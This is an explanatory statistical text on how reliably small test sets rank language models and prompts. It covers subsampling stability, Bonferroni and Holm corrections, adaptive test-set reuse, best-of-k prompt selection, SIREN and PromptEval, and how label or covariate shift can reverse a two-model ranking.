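Suppose someone draws a share $f$ of the items without replacement. The standard deviation of the gap between the score on that part and the score on the full set is

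$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \text{the standard error of the full score}.$$

With 90% of the items, the factor is one third, so the test understates the noise threefold. The part and the whole agree largely because they share most of their data. With half of the items, the factor is exactly 1, because the score on one half differs from the full score by half of the gap between the two halves, which has the same standard error as the full score.

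A would stay ahead of B in more than 99% of random subsamples containing 90% of the 200 texts, but in only about 88% of random halves. A company that ran only the 90% test would think its choice was settled.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for KINA, a set of 899 difficult multiple-choice questions from 261 disciplines. For each subsample size, the paper compares the ranking of the top ten models on 1,000 random subsamples with their ranking on the full set.

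| Share of items drawn | Noise relative to the full set's sampling error | Kendall's tau, top ten | Leader stays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.97 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.93 | 98% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 94% |

The second column assumes that they drew items without replacement, which fits the pattern of their results. If so, the 50% row is the relevant one. A tau of 0.89 among ten models means that, on average, about 2.5 of the 45 pairs were in the opposite order. The leader usually stayed first because it was 3.25 points ahead of the next model.

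In that row, a lead of 3.25 points holds in 94% of half-samples, so its standard error must be around two points. Jin and colleagues warn that KINA can't resolve gaps below about two points, but a gap between these two models would have to be about four points to be significant at the 5% level.

Even the 50% test slightly overstates how stable the ranking is. It starts from the observed gaps between models, which luck has tended to widen. It also compares a noisy ranking with a fixed one, whereas the rankings from two separate test sets would both be noisy. To imitate the difference between two sets of the full size, a subsample would have to contain only a third of the items.

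The definition of agreement matters as much as the size of the subsample. *PubTables-v2* (Smock, Sokolov and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement in three ways on 7,680 document pages from which models had to extract tables.

| Pages drawn | All pairs in the same order | Neighbouring pairs in the same order | Whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | about 90% | 67% | under 1% |
| 4,000 | not stated | 90% | 33% |

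With 63 pages, agreement over all pairs looks high because most pairs are of models so far apart that any test would order them correctly. Only five of the 15 pairs among six models are neighbours in the ranking, and the share shrinks as models are added. Agreement between neighbours is more relevant to choosing between the top two models, and a coin toss would give 50%. Smock and colleagues found about 76% agreement between neighbours with 500 pages.

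The 4,000 pages are 52% of the full set, so that row shows roughly how noisy the full ranking is. Even with 7,680 pages, some neighbouring models could easily be in the wrong order. Smock and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the tables, because different models fail on different kinds. Customer messages may be more uniform, but the models' scores may also be closer together.

Neither measure directly shows how secure first place is. On SWE-bench Verified, well over a hundred entries would not come first in any plausible redraw, so agreement over all pairs is bound to look good. Yet each of the two leaders came first in less than a third of the draws.

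In *PolyRoute*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) tested 13 systems on a task much like the company's, sending each of 322 support messages, in 12 languages, to one of three departments. They resampled the messages 2,000 times and averaged each system's rank. A prompted language model had an average rank of 1.4, and the best fine-tuned model had 1.7. The next three, all fine-tuned, were between 3.9 and 4.3.

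These averages suggest a clear break after second place. But paired tests at the 1% level could not separate the leader from any of those four fine-tuned models. An average position reflects how often one system finishes ahead of another, and a system can finish ahead in most redraws without strong evidence that it is better. The leader's accuracy was 97.2%, the second system's was 96.6%, and the test could resolve differences of only about 3.6 points among the top five fine-tuned systems. Retraining the best of these with three random seeds gave scores from 95.7% to 96.9%, a wider range than the gap between first and second place. (A language model wrote all the messages and their labels, so the results show how such a test behaves better than they show which system would do best on real customers.)

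### Testing many pairs at once

Someone who tests enough pairs of models at the 5% level will find a significant difference sooner or later. If all six models were equally good, the chance that at least one of the 15 pairs would differ significantly is about 37%. (It is lower than the 54% that 15 independent tests would give, because the pairs share models.)

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 15 tests a p-value has to be below 0.0033. With 26 discordant texts, A would then have to win at least 21 to 5 instead of 19 to 7, which is a lead of eight points instead of six. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni and often finds more significant differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

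The company has to count the tests between all pairs of models, even though it only wants to compare A with the other five, because it chose A for its score. If all six models are equally good, picking the highest scorer and testing it against the rest gives the same chance of a false alarm as testing every pair. Five would be the right number of tests only if the company had named A beforehand, for instance because it already uses A. A 20-to-6 win would then be enough.

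Khan and Kumar K S show that most significant results can remain significant after a Bonferroni correction when many differences are large. Of their 78 pairs, 55 differed at the 1% level before the correction and 48 after it.

RULER's rank intervals have no such correction. Each covers at least 80% of one model's draws, but Xu and colleagues say that joint coverage is not guaranteed. Some of the 173 intervals probably miss their model's true position.

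Corrections for multiple tests apply to claims that one model is better than another, and the company can choose A without making that claim. The corrections also don't change A's score, so even if A's lead is still statistically significant after correction, the measured lead may be larger than the true one.

### Using one test set over many rounds

The calculations so far assume that the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, a team looks at the results, changes something and tests again on the same items, so each new candidate depends on earlier scores. Statisticians call this *adaptive reuse*, and in theory it can inflate scores much faster than picking from a fixed list.

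Suppose someone who has never read the company's 200 texts submits 100 lists of random labels, each right half the time on average. The best list should score about 59%. If this person learns every list's score, they can do better by reversing the labels in every list that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to 52.8%, and then taking a majority vote of the 100 lists on each text. The vote would be right on about 71% of the 200 texts, but still on only 50% of new texts.

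The trick works because each score contains a little information about the correct labels, and the vote combines that information. With this kind of reuse, the excess grows at first with the square root of the number of candidates, whereas with a fixed list it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, reduces this problem by splitting each test set in two. Competitors see their score on the public part each time they submit, but the private part determines the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that this protects the final ranking but that the public scores can still become inflated. They propose publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the competitor's previous best, which reveals much less about the labels. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) proposes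 a variant that publishes a score from a bootstrap resample instead of the actual score.

Real competitors seem to overfit far less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private results in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A plausible reason is that competitors try to build good models rather than extract the labels. Their entries also resemble each other, and as with the six models above, similar errors mean that scores differ less by chance, so the winner's score is less inflated.

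Later accounts mostly agree but add limited new evidence. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says the result deeply surprised its own authors, and uses it to argue that public scores were a good guide to the private ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reviews 15 years of competitions and finds that public and private scores generally move together, but with considerable variance.

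This is only partly reassuring for a company with 200 texts. Choosing among the same candidates would inflate the winner's score only a tenth as much on 20,000 items as on 200, so results from competitions with big test sets are weak evidence about small ones. One of the paper's reviewers raised the same issue in the published NeurIPS reviews (2019), asking for a plot of overfitting against test size and a recommended minimum size.

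Small private sets also make the question hard to settle. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a document search leaderboard, the top system on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private queries, depending on the measure. Its developers may have fitted it to the public queries, but a good system could also fall that far by chance on only 45 queries.

According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems each had a true score of 50%, we would expect the best to score about 69% on 100 tasks, even if nobody adapted to earlier results. The real entries differed in ability and many were related, so this calculation does not estimate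 how much the actual top score was inflated. But it shows that keeping the tasks secret is not enough to prevent an inflated top score when the organisers publish so many scores.

Reusing the test set can also favour the model a company already has. Suppose the company keeps A and, a few months later, tests a seventh model on the same 200 texts and compares it with A's old results. If all seven models are equally good, the new one has only a one-in-seven chance of coming out ahead, because A's score includes the luck that made it the best of six. If the new model is really three points better than the other six, which are equally good, it will beat A about 60% of the time on the old texts and almost 90% of the time on fresh ones.

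When the company seriously considers replacing A, it should therefore label a new random batch of texts and run both A and the candidate on it. It can still use the old 200 texts to discard candidates that are clearly worse. It should also record every model and prompt it has tried on those 200 texts, including the failures, because judging how much luck is in the top score requires knowing how many scores it beat.

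## Best configuration or typical performance

The company tests each of its six models with five prompts, so every model has five scores. It could rank the models by highest score or by average score, and the two rankings can differ. A model that does very well with one prompt and poorly with the other four may rank first by highest score and last by average.

### Three scores for one model

A model's *best-configuration score* is its highest score over the configurations tried. Its *typical score* is the mean or median over a stated set of reasonable configurations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, add a third quantity, which describes a way of working and not any particular prompt. It is the accuracy to expect on new data from tuning a model with a fixed budget and then deploying whatever the tuning returns:

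$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}},\, \hat a(B; D))\big].$$

Here $D$ is the labelled sample used for tuning, $\hat a(B;D)$ is the configuration that tuning with budget $B$ returns, and $\mu$ is that configuration's expected score on a new item $W^{\text{new}}$. The average is over new items, other samples $D$ that could have been drawn, and any randomness in the tuning.

The company will probably run one prompt on every message, so it needs to know how accurate that prompt is on new messages. Averaging in the other four would penalise a model for prompts nobody will use. This is a good reason to rank models by their best configuration, as long as someone tunes the prompt carefully and then leaves it alone.

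Prompts seldom stay fixed, though. The company may change what counts as a complaint, or someone may reword the instructions without repeating the test. A model that does about equally well with every reasonable prompt is the safer choice in that case. The typical score is also a better guide for users who won't tune their prompts, such as twenty regional offices that each write their own instructions. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest using the median score across prompts for typical performance, the 95th percentile for an expert prompt writer, and the 5th for a user who knows nothing about prompting.

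A consultancy that builds a classifier for a different client every month needs the third quantity. It wants to know which model tends to do best after a day of tuning, because it will never reuse the best prompt from one project on the next.

The typical score depends on which prompts are in the set. Suppose a model's five prompts score 74.5%, 78%, 80.5%, 82% and 85%, for a mean of 80%. If staff add a sixth prompt that confuses the model and scores 50%, the mean falls to 75% although the model hasn't changed. The median falls only from 80.5% to 79.25%, so the median is the better summary when an occasional prompt fails completely.

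### How much of a prompt's lead is real

Those five scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If prompt scores are roughly normal with a mean of 80% and that standard deviation, the best of five should average about 80 + 1.16 × 4 ≈ 85%. Some of the spread is due to luck, so the best prompt will usually do worse on new texts than it did in the test.

The size of this luck depends on the discordance rate between two prompts. Suppose it is $d$ = 13%, the same as between models A and B. The difference between two equally good prompts then has a variance of about $d/n$, and each prompt contributes half of it. Subtracting this from the observed variance $s^2$ leaves an estimate of the real variance between prompts:

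$$\sigma^2_{\text{real}} = s^2 - \frac{d}{2n}.$$

The winning prompt keeps only the real share of its lead over the average:

$$\text{expected score on new texts} = \bar s + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{real}}}{s^2}\,(s_{\max} - \bar s).$$

On 200 texts, luck accounts for 3.25 of the 16 squared percentage points of variance in the prompts' scores. The winner keeps 80% of its 4.7-point lead over the average prompt, so it should score about 83.7% on new texts. On 50 texts, luck accounts for 13 of the 16, and the winner keeps only 19% of its lead. Its expected score is then 80.9%, less than one point above the average prompt.

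Now compare this model with a steady rival that averages 82% and has no real differences between its prompts.

| | 200 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-sensitive model: average | 80% | 80% |
| Its best prompt in the test | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Its best prompt on new texts | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| Steady rival: average | 82% | 82% |
| Its best prompt in the test | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Its best prompt on new texts | 82% | 82% |

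With 200 texts, a company that will use one prompt should choose the prompt-sensitive model, although its average is two points lower. With 50 texts, the same observed spread is weak evidence that the prompts really differ, and the rival is the better choice. Luck alone would give the rival a spread of 3.6 points on 50 texts, so the company could hardly tell which model is sensitive to prompts.

Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two sets of answers, checks whether the prompts differ at all. For five prompts with a spread of 4 points, it gives a p-value of about 0.0006 on 200 texts and 0.30 on 50. Five prompts are also too few to measure a spread precisely, so the expected scores above are rough.

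Choosing a prompt on a small set can still be worthwhile if the prompts really differ. If the real spread were 3.6 points, the best of five prompts chosen on 200 texts would score 83.7% on new texts, and one chosen on 50 would score 82.9%. The prompt with the highest true score would get about 84.2%. Choosing on 50 texts would therefore still give most of the available improvement, even though the winner's test score would be about three points too high.

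When staff have tried many prompts, they can estimate the luck by resampling. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compare the best prompt's gain over a starting prompt with the gain that chance alone would produce:

1. Draw test items at random with replacement, using the same draw for every prompt.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt, then subtract its gain on the real test set. Every prompt now has an average gain of about zero.
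3. Record the largest of these gains.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times. The average is the gain to expect from the best of that many useless prompts.

The main measure was balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on the two classes) in the group of texts where it was lowest. On a task of finding toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 that chance alone would have given. When all 3,584 comments were scored together, the best gain was 0.7 points, against 0.8 from chance. On a task of spotting contradictions between sentences, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, against 1.4 from chance, and 15 of the prompts significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test. Tuning therefore produced real improvements on the contradiction task but probably none on the toxic comment task.

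The toxicity prompts did change the model's answers, moving it between flagging too many comments and flagging too few. As a result, 31 of the 36 prompts differed significantly from the starting prompt in accuracy on the model's weaker class. The company could likewise find that some prompts catch more complaints but raise more false alarms, leaving overall accuracy about the same.

### The top prompt changes more than the ranking

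In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts on random subsets of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects). They drew five subsets of each size and ran every prompt on the same questions within a subset. The table shows the results for three small open models on subsets of 200 questions.

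| Model and benchmark | Kendall's tau between subsets | Pairs of subsets with the same top prompt | Different top prompts in five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.72 | 20% | 3 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.77 | 20% | 3 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.53 | 30% | 3 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.46 | 0% | 5 |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.68 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.70 | 10% | 4 |

With 50 questions, tau ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. The rankings agree moderately well because the bad prompts rank low on every subset, but the order of the good ones is close to random, so any claim to have found the single best prompt is doubtful. The instability matters less to someone who only needs a good prompt, since Du and colleagues attribute most of it to prompts with similar average scores.

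They also tried a more cautious way to choose a prompt. For each prompt, they averaged its scores over four subsets and subtracted a penalty for high variation. They then tested the chosen prompt on the fifth subset. This rule did better than choosing the highest average in 6 of 18 cases, worse in 4, and the same in 8. The largest gain was from 22.8% to 31.2%, for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, but those scores had standard deviations of about 13 points. The rule is easy to apply, but the evidence is too weak to recommend it.

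### When one model gets more prompts

A model's best-configuration score tends to rise with the number of configurations tried. Suppose staff try five prompts with model A and one with model B, and all six combinations are equally good. If each is equally likely to score highest, A wins five times out of six. Labelling more texts would reduce A's average lead but not its chance of winning.

Zhang and colleagues show this in a simulation with 500 items. Two systems and all their configurations have the same true score, and one system always gets three configurations.

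| Configurations tried for the other system | How far its best score is too high | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The last figure is almost exactly 50 out of 53, as expected from the argument above. In a related simulation, the usual 95% confidence interval around the highest score among 50 equally good configurations contained the true score only 49% of the time.

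Real prompts for one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the advantage is usually smaller than in these simulations. But it could still matter for A and B. If two equally good prompts for A give different answers on 13% of texts, the best of five will score about 2.1 points too high on 200 texts, which is most of A's three-point lead. If some prompts really are better than others, extra tuning also makes A more accurate, which benefits the company if it deploys A. The comparison would still be weak evidence of which model is better after the same amount of tuning.

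Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured this effect on a ranking of six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. They ran about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others used the leaderboard's defaults. Someone choosing the prompts for every model could put any of the six first by giving that model its best prompts and the rest their worst.

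The second case is an upper limit, since developers normally control only their own prompts. The models were also small, and some were unusually sensitive to wording. On several tasks, the default prompts gave some models scores near the bottom of the range for reasonable prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that a user could gain up to 10 points by trying even a small set of prompts, which is a reason to tune prompts as well as to distrust rankings based on one prompt.

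Researchers faced the same problem before prompting, when they tuned settings such as the learning rate. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of settings tried, instead of a single maximum. Their estimate for $k$ trials is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_k^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V \le v)^k - \hat P(V < v)^k\right),$$

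where $\hat P$ is the share of the observed scores at or below (or strictly below) $v$. The bracket is the probability that the best of $k$ random draws equals $v$. They tried 50 random settings for each of two methods of sorting film reviews into five classes. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected best score with fewer than about 10 trials, and a neural network did with more. "Which method is better?" had no answer until someone stated the budget.

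Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. The original formula draws scores with replacement, so in the earlier example it can pick the same one of the five prompts twice, which tends to make the estimated maximum too low. Drawing without replacement removes this bias.

| Prompts tried | With replacement | Without replacement |
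|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 85.0% |

If the company has five prompts for this model and only two for another, it can compare 82.5% with the other model's better score, which removes the advantage of having tried more prompts. This assumes that the prompts are like random draws from one pool. If staff wrote each prompt after studying the mistakes of the last, the order matters and the calculation doesn't apply. Both versions also use scores on the test items, so they still depend partly on which items happened to be drawn.

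### Scoring the whole tuning procedure

The most direct way to measure a tuning procedure is to run it many times on different labelled items and score each result on new ones. The rotation described earlier does this for a fixed list of prompts, with the company picking a configuration on 160 texts and scoring it on the other 40. Repeating the procedure takes a lot of compute when each run involves hours of automatic search.

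Zhang and colleagues offer a cheaper method, SIREN, which starts after a single search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of configurations that the search produced.
2. Take a separate pool of labelled items and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every configuration on one half, and turn the scores into weights that favour the better ones.
4. Score every configuration on the other half, and average these scores using the weights.
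5. Repeat for ten random splits and average the results.

A bootstrap that gives the items random weights produces a confidence interval. It accounts for each item's effect on the scores and on the choice of weights, without running the search again.

One test of SIREN used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 open models and four search budgets. For mathematics questions and random search, this gave 44 combinations of model and budget. The naive method, which reports the best configuration's score on the whole pool, gave estimates that averaged 3.06 points above the study's reference value. Its result for whether tuning beat the default prompt was correct in only 21 of the 44 cases. SIREN's average error was −0.01 points, and its result was correct in 42 cases.

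The reference value is the value of a *soft* selection rule, not the accuracy of the best configuration. A soft rule deploys each configuration with a probability that depends on its score. In these experiments the probability was proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1. When choosing between two configurations that score 30% and 20%, the rule uses the better one only 52.5% of the time. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and most of the 3.06 points may be the difference between a best score and a typical one. The figures may thus be a weaker argument against reporting the best score than they appear.

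Another comparison in the study supports this reading. The study picked the winner on one half of the pool and scored it on the other half, repeating this for ten splits. The winners' average score was still 2.25 points above the reference. Luck on the selection items can therefore explain at most about 0.8 of the 3.06 points.

The results for one model, Phi-3.5, show how this affects the count of correct decisions. With the smallest search budget, the default prompt scored 19.2%, the soft reference was 17.5%, and the best configuration scored 23.4%. Because the soft reference is below the default, the study counts the naive method as wrong for concluding that tuning helped. But picking the winner on one half of the data and scoring it on the other gave 23.5%, so deploying it would probably have gained about four points over the default.

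Zhang and colleagues report a fairer comparison in an appendix, where they judge each method against the rule it describes. Over 176 combinations, covering mathematics and law questions and two kinds of search, the average error was 0.22 points for the naive method and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about tuning in 165 cases. This check probably understates the naive method's problem, because it treats scores on the full pool as true and so counts any luck in that pool as real accuracy. Even so, SIREN's large advantage in the main results comes mostly from estimating something different from what the naive method estimates.

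SIREN is still useful for someone who wants a confidence interval that accounts for selection. In a simulation with two nearly tied configurations, 95% intervals for picking a single winner contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, while intervals for the soft rule contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. But the company will deploy one prompt, so it would learn more from scoring that prompt on its Evaluate texts.

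SIREN also depends on a single search, and another search might have produced a better or worse shortlist. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated a search ten times on law questions, using five different samples of 100 tuning items. The configurations it returned averaged 35.2% on new questions, and SIREN's estimate from one of the runs was 35.0%. But the confidence interval for the gap between that run's soft rule and the average returned configuration ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points. Ten searches were too few to show that one run reliably indicates how well the search procedure performs.

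### Prompt effects beside the gaps between models

Prompts can change scores without changing which model comes first. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts of increasing detail. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between its best and worst prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst model was 0.242, about seven times as large.

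Kendall's tau between the rankings under different prompts averaged 0.68, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Individual models moved by up to seven places. Most of these changes were in the middle of the table, and the strong and weak groups stayed separate. Neighbouring models were about 0.017 apart on average, so a typical prompt effect could move a model past two of its neighbours.

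Maia Polo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study, which ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average score across all subjects with every template. Within single subjects, the gap between a model's best and worst template averaged around 10 points. Some of that gap is luck. MMLU has about 250 questions per subject, and if each pair of templates gave different results on 13% of them, the best and worst of 100 equally good templates would differ by about eight points by chance.

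Running every template on every question is expensive, so Maia Polo and colleagues developed a method, PromptEval, that runs only a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that prompt $i$ gets question $j$ right is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the prompt and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the question. The method spreads the runs evenly over prompts and questions, estimates these values, fills in the missing results and reads off the median and other percentiles. On MMLU it could estimate the distribution over 100 templates for about the price of running two templates in full. Medians needed few runs, but the extremes, which include the best prompt, needed more.

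PromptEval reduces the number of model runs needed, but not the number of labels. The company can run all 30 combinations on 200 short messages for very little money, so it doesn't need to predict missing results. Its problem is that it has few labelled messages, and predicting results for the same 200 adds no information about other messages.

Prompt effects matter most when models are close in ability. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers of four similarly able models, using different instruction templates for the judge. The order of the four models changed with 36% of the templates. A and B are three points apart, so they are more like these four models than like the top and bottom models on the German benchmark.

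Such a comparison can favour one model even when every model gets the same prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues found no set of templates that worked best across models. Marchenko and Somov took four tuned prompts that had significantly improved one model on its weakest group of texts, and ran them on two other models. None of the gains carried over, and two of the prompts made at least one of the other models significantly worse. If staff wrote all five prompts while reading A's mistakes, testing each model with the same number of prompts would still favour A.

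It helps to compare A and B separately under each of the five prompts. If A leads by about three points every time, the choice of prompt is unlikely to explain its lead. If A leads with three prompts and B with two, the company should compare the models on new texts, using the best prompt for each. Even five wins for A would be much weaker evidence than wins on five separate test sets, because all five comparisons use the same 200 texts, and if those texts happen to suit A, they will probably suit it under every prompt.

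## Working out whether a change in the data would change the order

A's three-point lead applies to messages like the 200 that staff labelled. By December the company may be receiving different kinds of messages. It can't know exactly how they will differ, but it can work out which changes would put B ahead.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a message and $y$ its correct label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies the main kinds of distribution shift by which part of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ changes.

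| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of messages, $p(x)$ | The right answer for a given message, $p(y \mid x)$ | More customers write by chat |
| Label shift | The share of each class, $p(y)$ | What the messages in each class are like, $p(x \mid y)$ | A bad month doubles the complaints |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given message, $p(y \mid x)$ | The mix of messages, $p(x)$ | Staff start to count refund requests as complaints |

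Under label shift, a model keeps its accuracy on each class because the messages within a class are still of the same sort, so the company can reweight its existing results by class. Under concept shift, the old results may be wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a paper on estimating class shares in unlabelled data, describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift and reports no known method designed for it.

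Real changes seldom fit one row of the table. If people complain more by chat than by email, a move to chat also changes the share of complaints. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) also gives examples where losing information about the inputs breaks the assumption behind covariate shift. The right label for each full message may stay the same while the share of complaints among "short messages sent by chat" changes. Strata are coarse descriptions like this one, so reweighting by them is always an approximation.

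### The lead as a weighted sum

Let $\delta_h$ be A's true score in stratum $h$ minus B's, and let $W_h$ be that stratum's share of the target population. A's overall lead is

$$\Delta = \sum_h W_h\,\delta_h.$$

The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so $\Delta$ lies between the smallest and the largest $\delta_h$. If A is ahead in every stratum, it stays ahead under any reweighting, even if both models' scores fall a lot. Changing the mix of strata can reverse the order only if A leads in some strata and trails in others.

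A and B are such a case. A trails by 15 points on complaints and leads by 7.5 on other texts. If a share $p$ of the messages are complaints, its lead in points is

$$\Delta = -15p + 7.5(1-p) = 7.5 - 22.5p.$$

The models tie when $p$ is one third, and B is ahead when $p$ is higher. This is why B came first on the balanced test set, where half the texts were complaints.

When there are many strata, a rough bound can save work. Moving a fraction $t$ of the messages between strata changes the lead by at most $t$ times the difference between the largest and smallest $\delta_h$. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) derives a similar bound for one model's error and notes that the direction of the move matters. For A and B the difference is 22.5 points, so A stays ahead if less than 13% of the messages move, and its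 lead grows if complaints become rarer.

Because the formula is linear, a short peak in complaints has a limited effect on the result for the whole year. Suppose complaints make up 15% of messages for ten months and 60% for two, with the same number of messages every month. The average share is 22.5%, and A is still ahead over the year by 2.4 points. The company could also use B for the two peak months, when A would trail by six points.

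The crossing point moves if one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a complaint is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, B is the better choice when $0.15\,pk > 0.075(1-p)$. At the present share of 20%, that means any $k$ above 2. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, describes a way to combine $p$ and $k$ on one scale from 0 to 1, $pk/(pk + 1 - p)$. A and B cross at one third on this scale. In Holte's example, a full decision tree and a one-level tree for screening credit applications cross at about 0.45, and the one-level tree is better above that. Holte notes that one can put confidence intervals on the difference at every point of the scale.

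The same reasoning can rule out models that are never the best choice. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, keep only the classifiers that are best under some combination of class shares and costs. Suppose a third model is right on 65% of complaints and 84% of other texts. It beats A on complaints and B on other texts, but no share of complaints makes it the best of the three. At the crossing point, where A and B both score 80%, it scores under 78%, and at every other share either A or B is further ahead of it.

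The weighted sum works for accuracy and average costs because both are averages over items. It doesn't work for measures such as macro-F1, which the company would have to recalculate for each mix. B overtakes A on macro-F1 when complaints reach only about 23% of the mix.

### How well the company knows the crossing point

The figure of one third looks precise, but it depends on very few texts. Only eight complaints separate the models, and B won seven of them. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.07, and the mid-p version gives 0.04. On other texts A won 15 to 3, with an exact p-value of 0.008. The standard errors of the two gaps are 6.7 and 2.6 points, so the standard error of A's lead at share $p$ is

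$$\sqrt{p^2 \times 6.7^2 + (1-p)^2 \times 2.6^2}.$$

| Share of complaints | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 | 1.5 to 11.2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 0.5 to 10.0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | −1.8 to 7.8 |
| 33% | 0.0 | −5.5 to 5.5 |
| 50% | −3.8 | −10.8 to 3.3 |
| 90% | −12.8 | −24.5 to −1.0 |

The interval includes zero for every share between about 12% and 80%, so the true crossing point could plausibly be anywhere in that range. The normal approximation is rough with only eight discordant complaints. Even with 400 complaints and 400 other texts, the same gaps would give a range of 21% to 45%.

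The data give little information about where the crossing point is, but better evidence that one exists. Medical statisticians face a similar question when one treatment may be better for some patients and worse for others, which they call a *qualitative interaction*. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes the Gail–Simon test for a treatment effect that points in opposite directions in women and men. With two groups, the test checks whether the less certain of the two opposite gaps is significant on its own in a one-sided test. For A and B that is the gap on complaints, whose exact one-sided p-value is 0.035. So the order probably does depend on the share of complaints.

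Failing to find such a reversal is weak evidence that there is none. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that the usual tests are not very powerful. It is also easy to find a false reversal, because if staff divide the 200 texts in twenty different ways, B will come out ahead in some small group by luck.

### How assumed mixes change published rankings

Public benchmarks also have a mix of prompts, though their makers rarely chose it with a particular use in mind. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested how far rankings depend on giving every prompt equal weight. It used four benchmarks with 1,005 to 1,221 test prompts each, and between 8 and 14 models of the time.

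In one experiment, researchers grouped the prompts by which models answered them correctly, then changed the weights within each group or kept only one typical prompt per group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. In another experiment, they drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts. Scores changed by up to 10% on three benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth, a summarisation task. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On the summarisation task, there were almost no swaps.

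The random weights reveal less about distribution shift than they seem to, because they match those of the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard way to imitate drawing a new sample from the *same* population. With 1,200 prompts and 100,000 draws, sampling error alone would spread the score of a model with 70% accuracy over 11 or 12 points, which is enough to explain the reported movement. The even split on ANLI shows mainly that the top two models were almost tied there. Applied to A and B, the method would put B ahead in about 12% of weightings, which again reflects only the sampling error of A's lead. A real shift tends to raise or lower the weight of a whole type of item at once, and independent weights on single prompts rarely imitate that.

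Another of their results is more useful for choosing strata. On ANLI, prompts tended to produce similar results when people had given similar reasons for a model's error on them, such as a failure to add up numbers, whereas prompts with similar wording did not. For the company, "sarcastic" or "mentions two orders" may therefore be a better stratum than "about deliveries".

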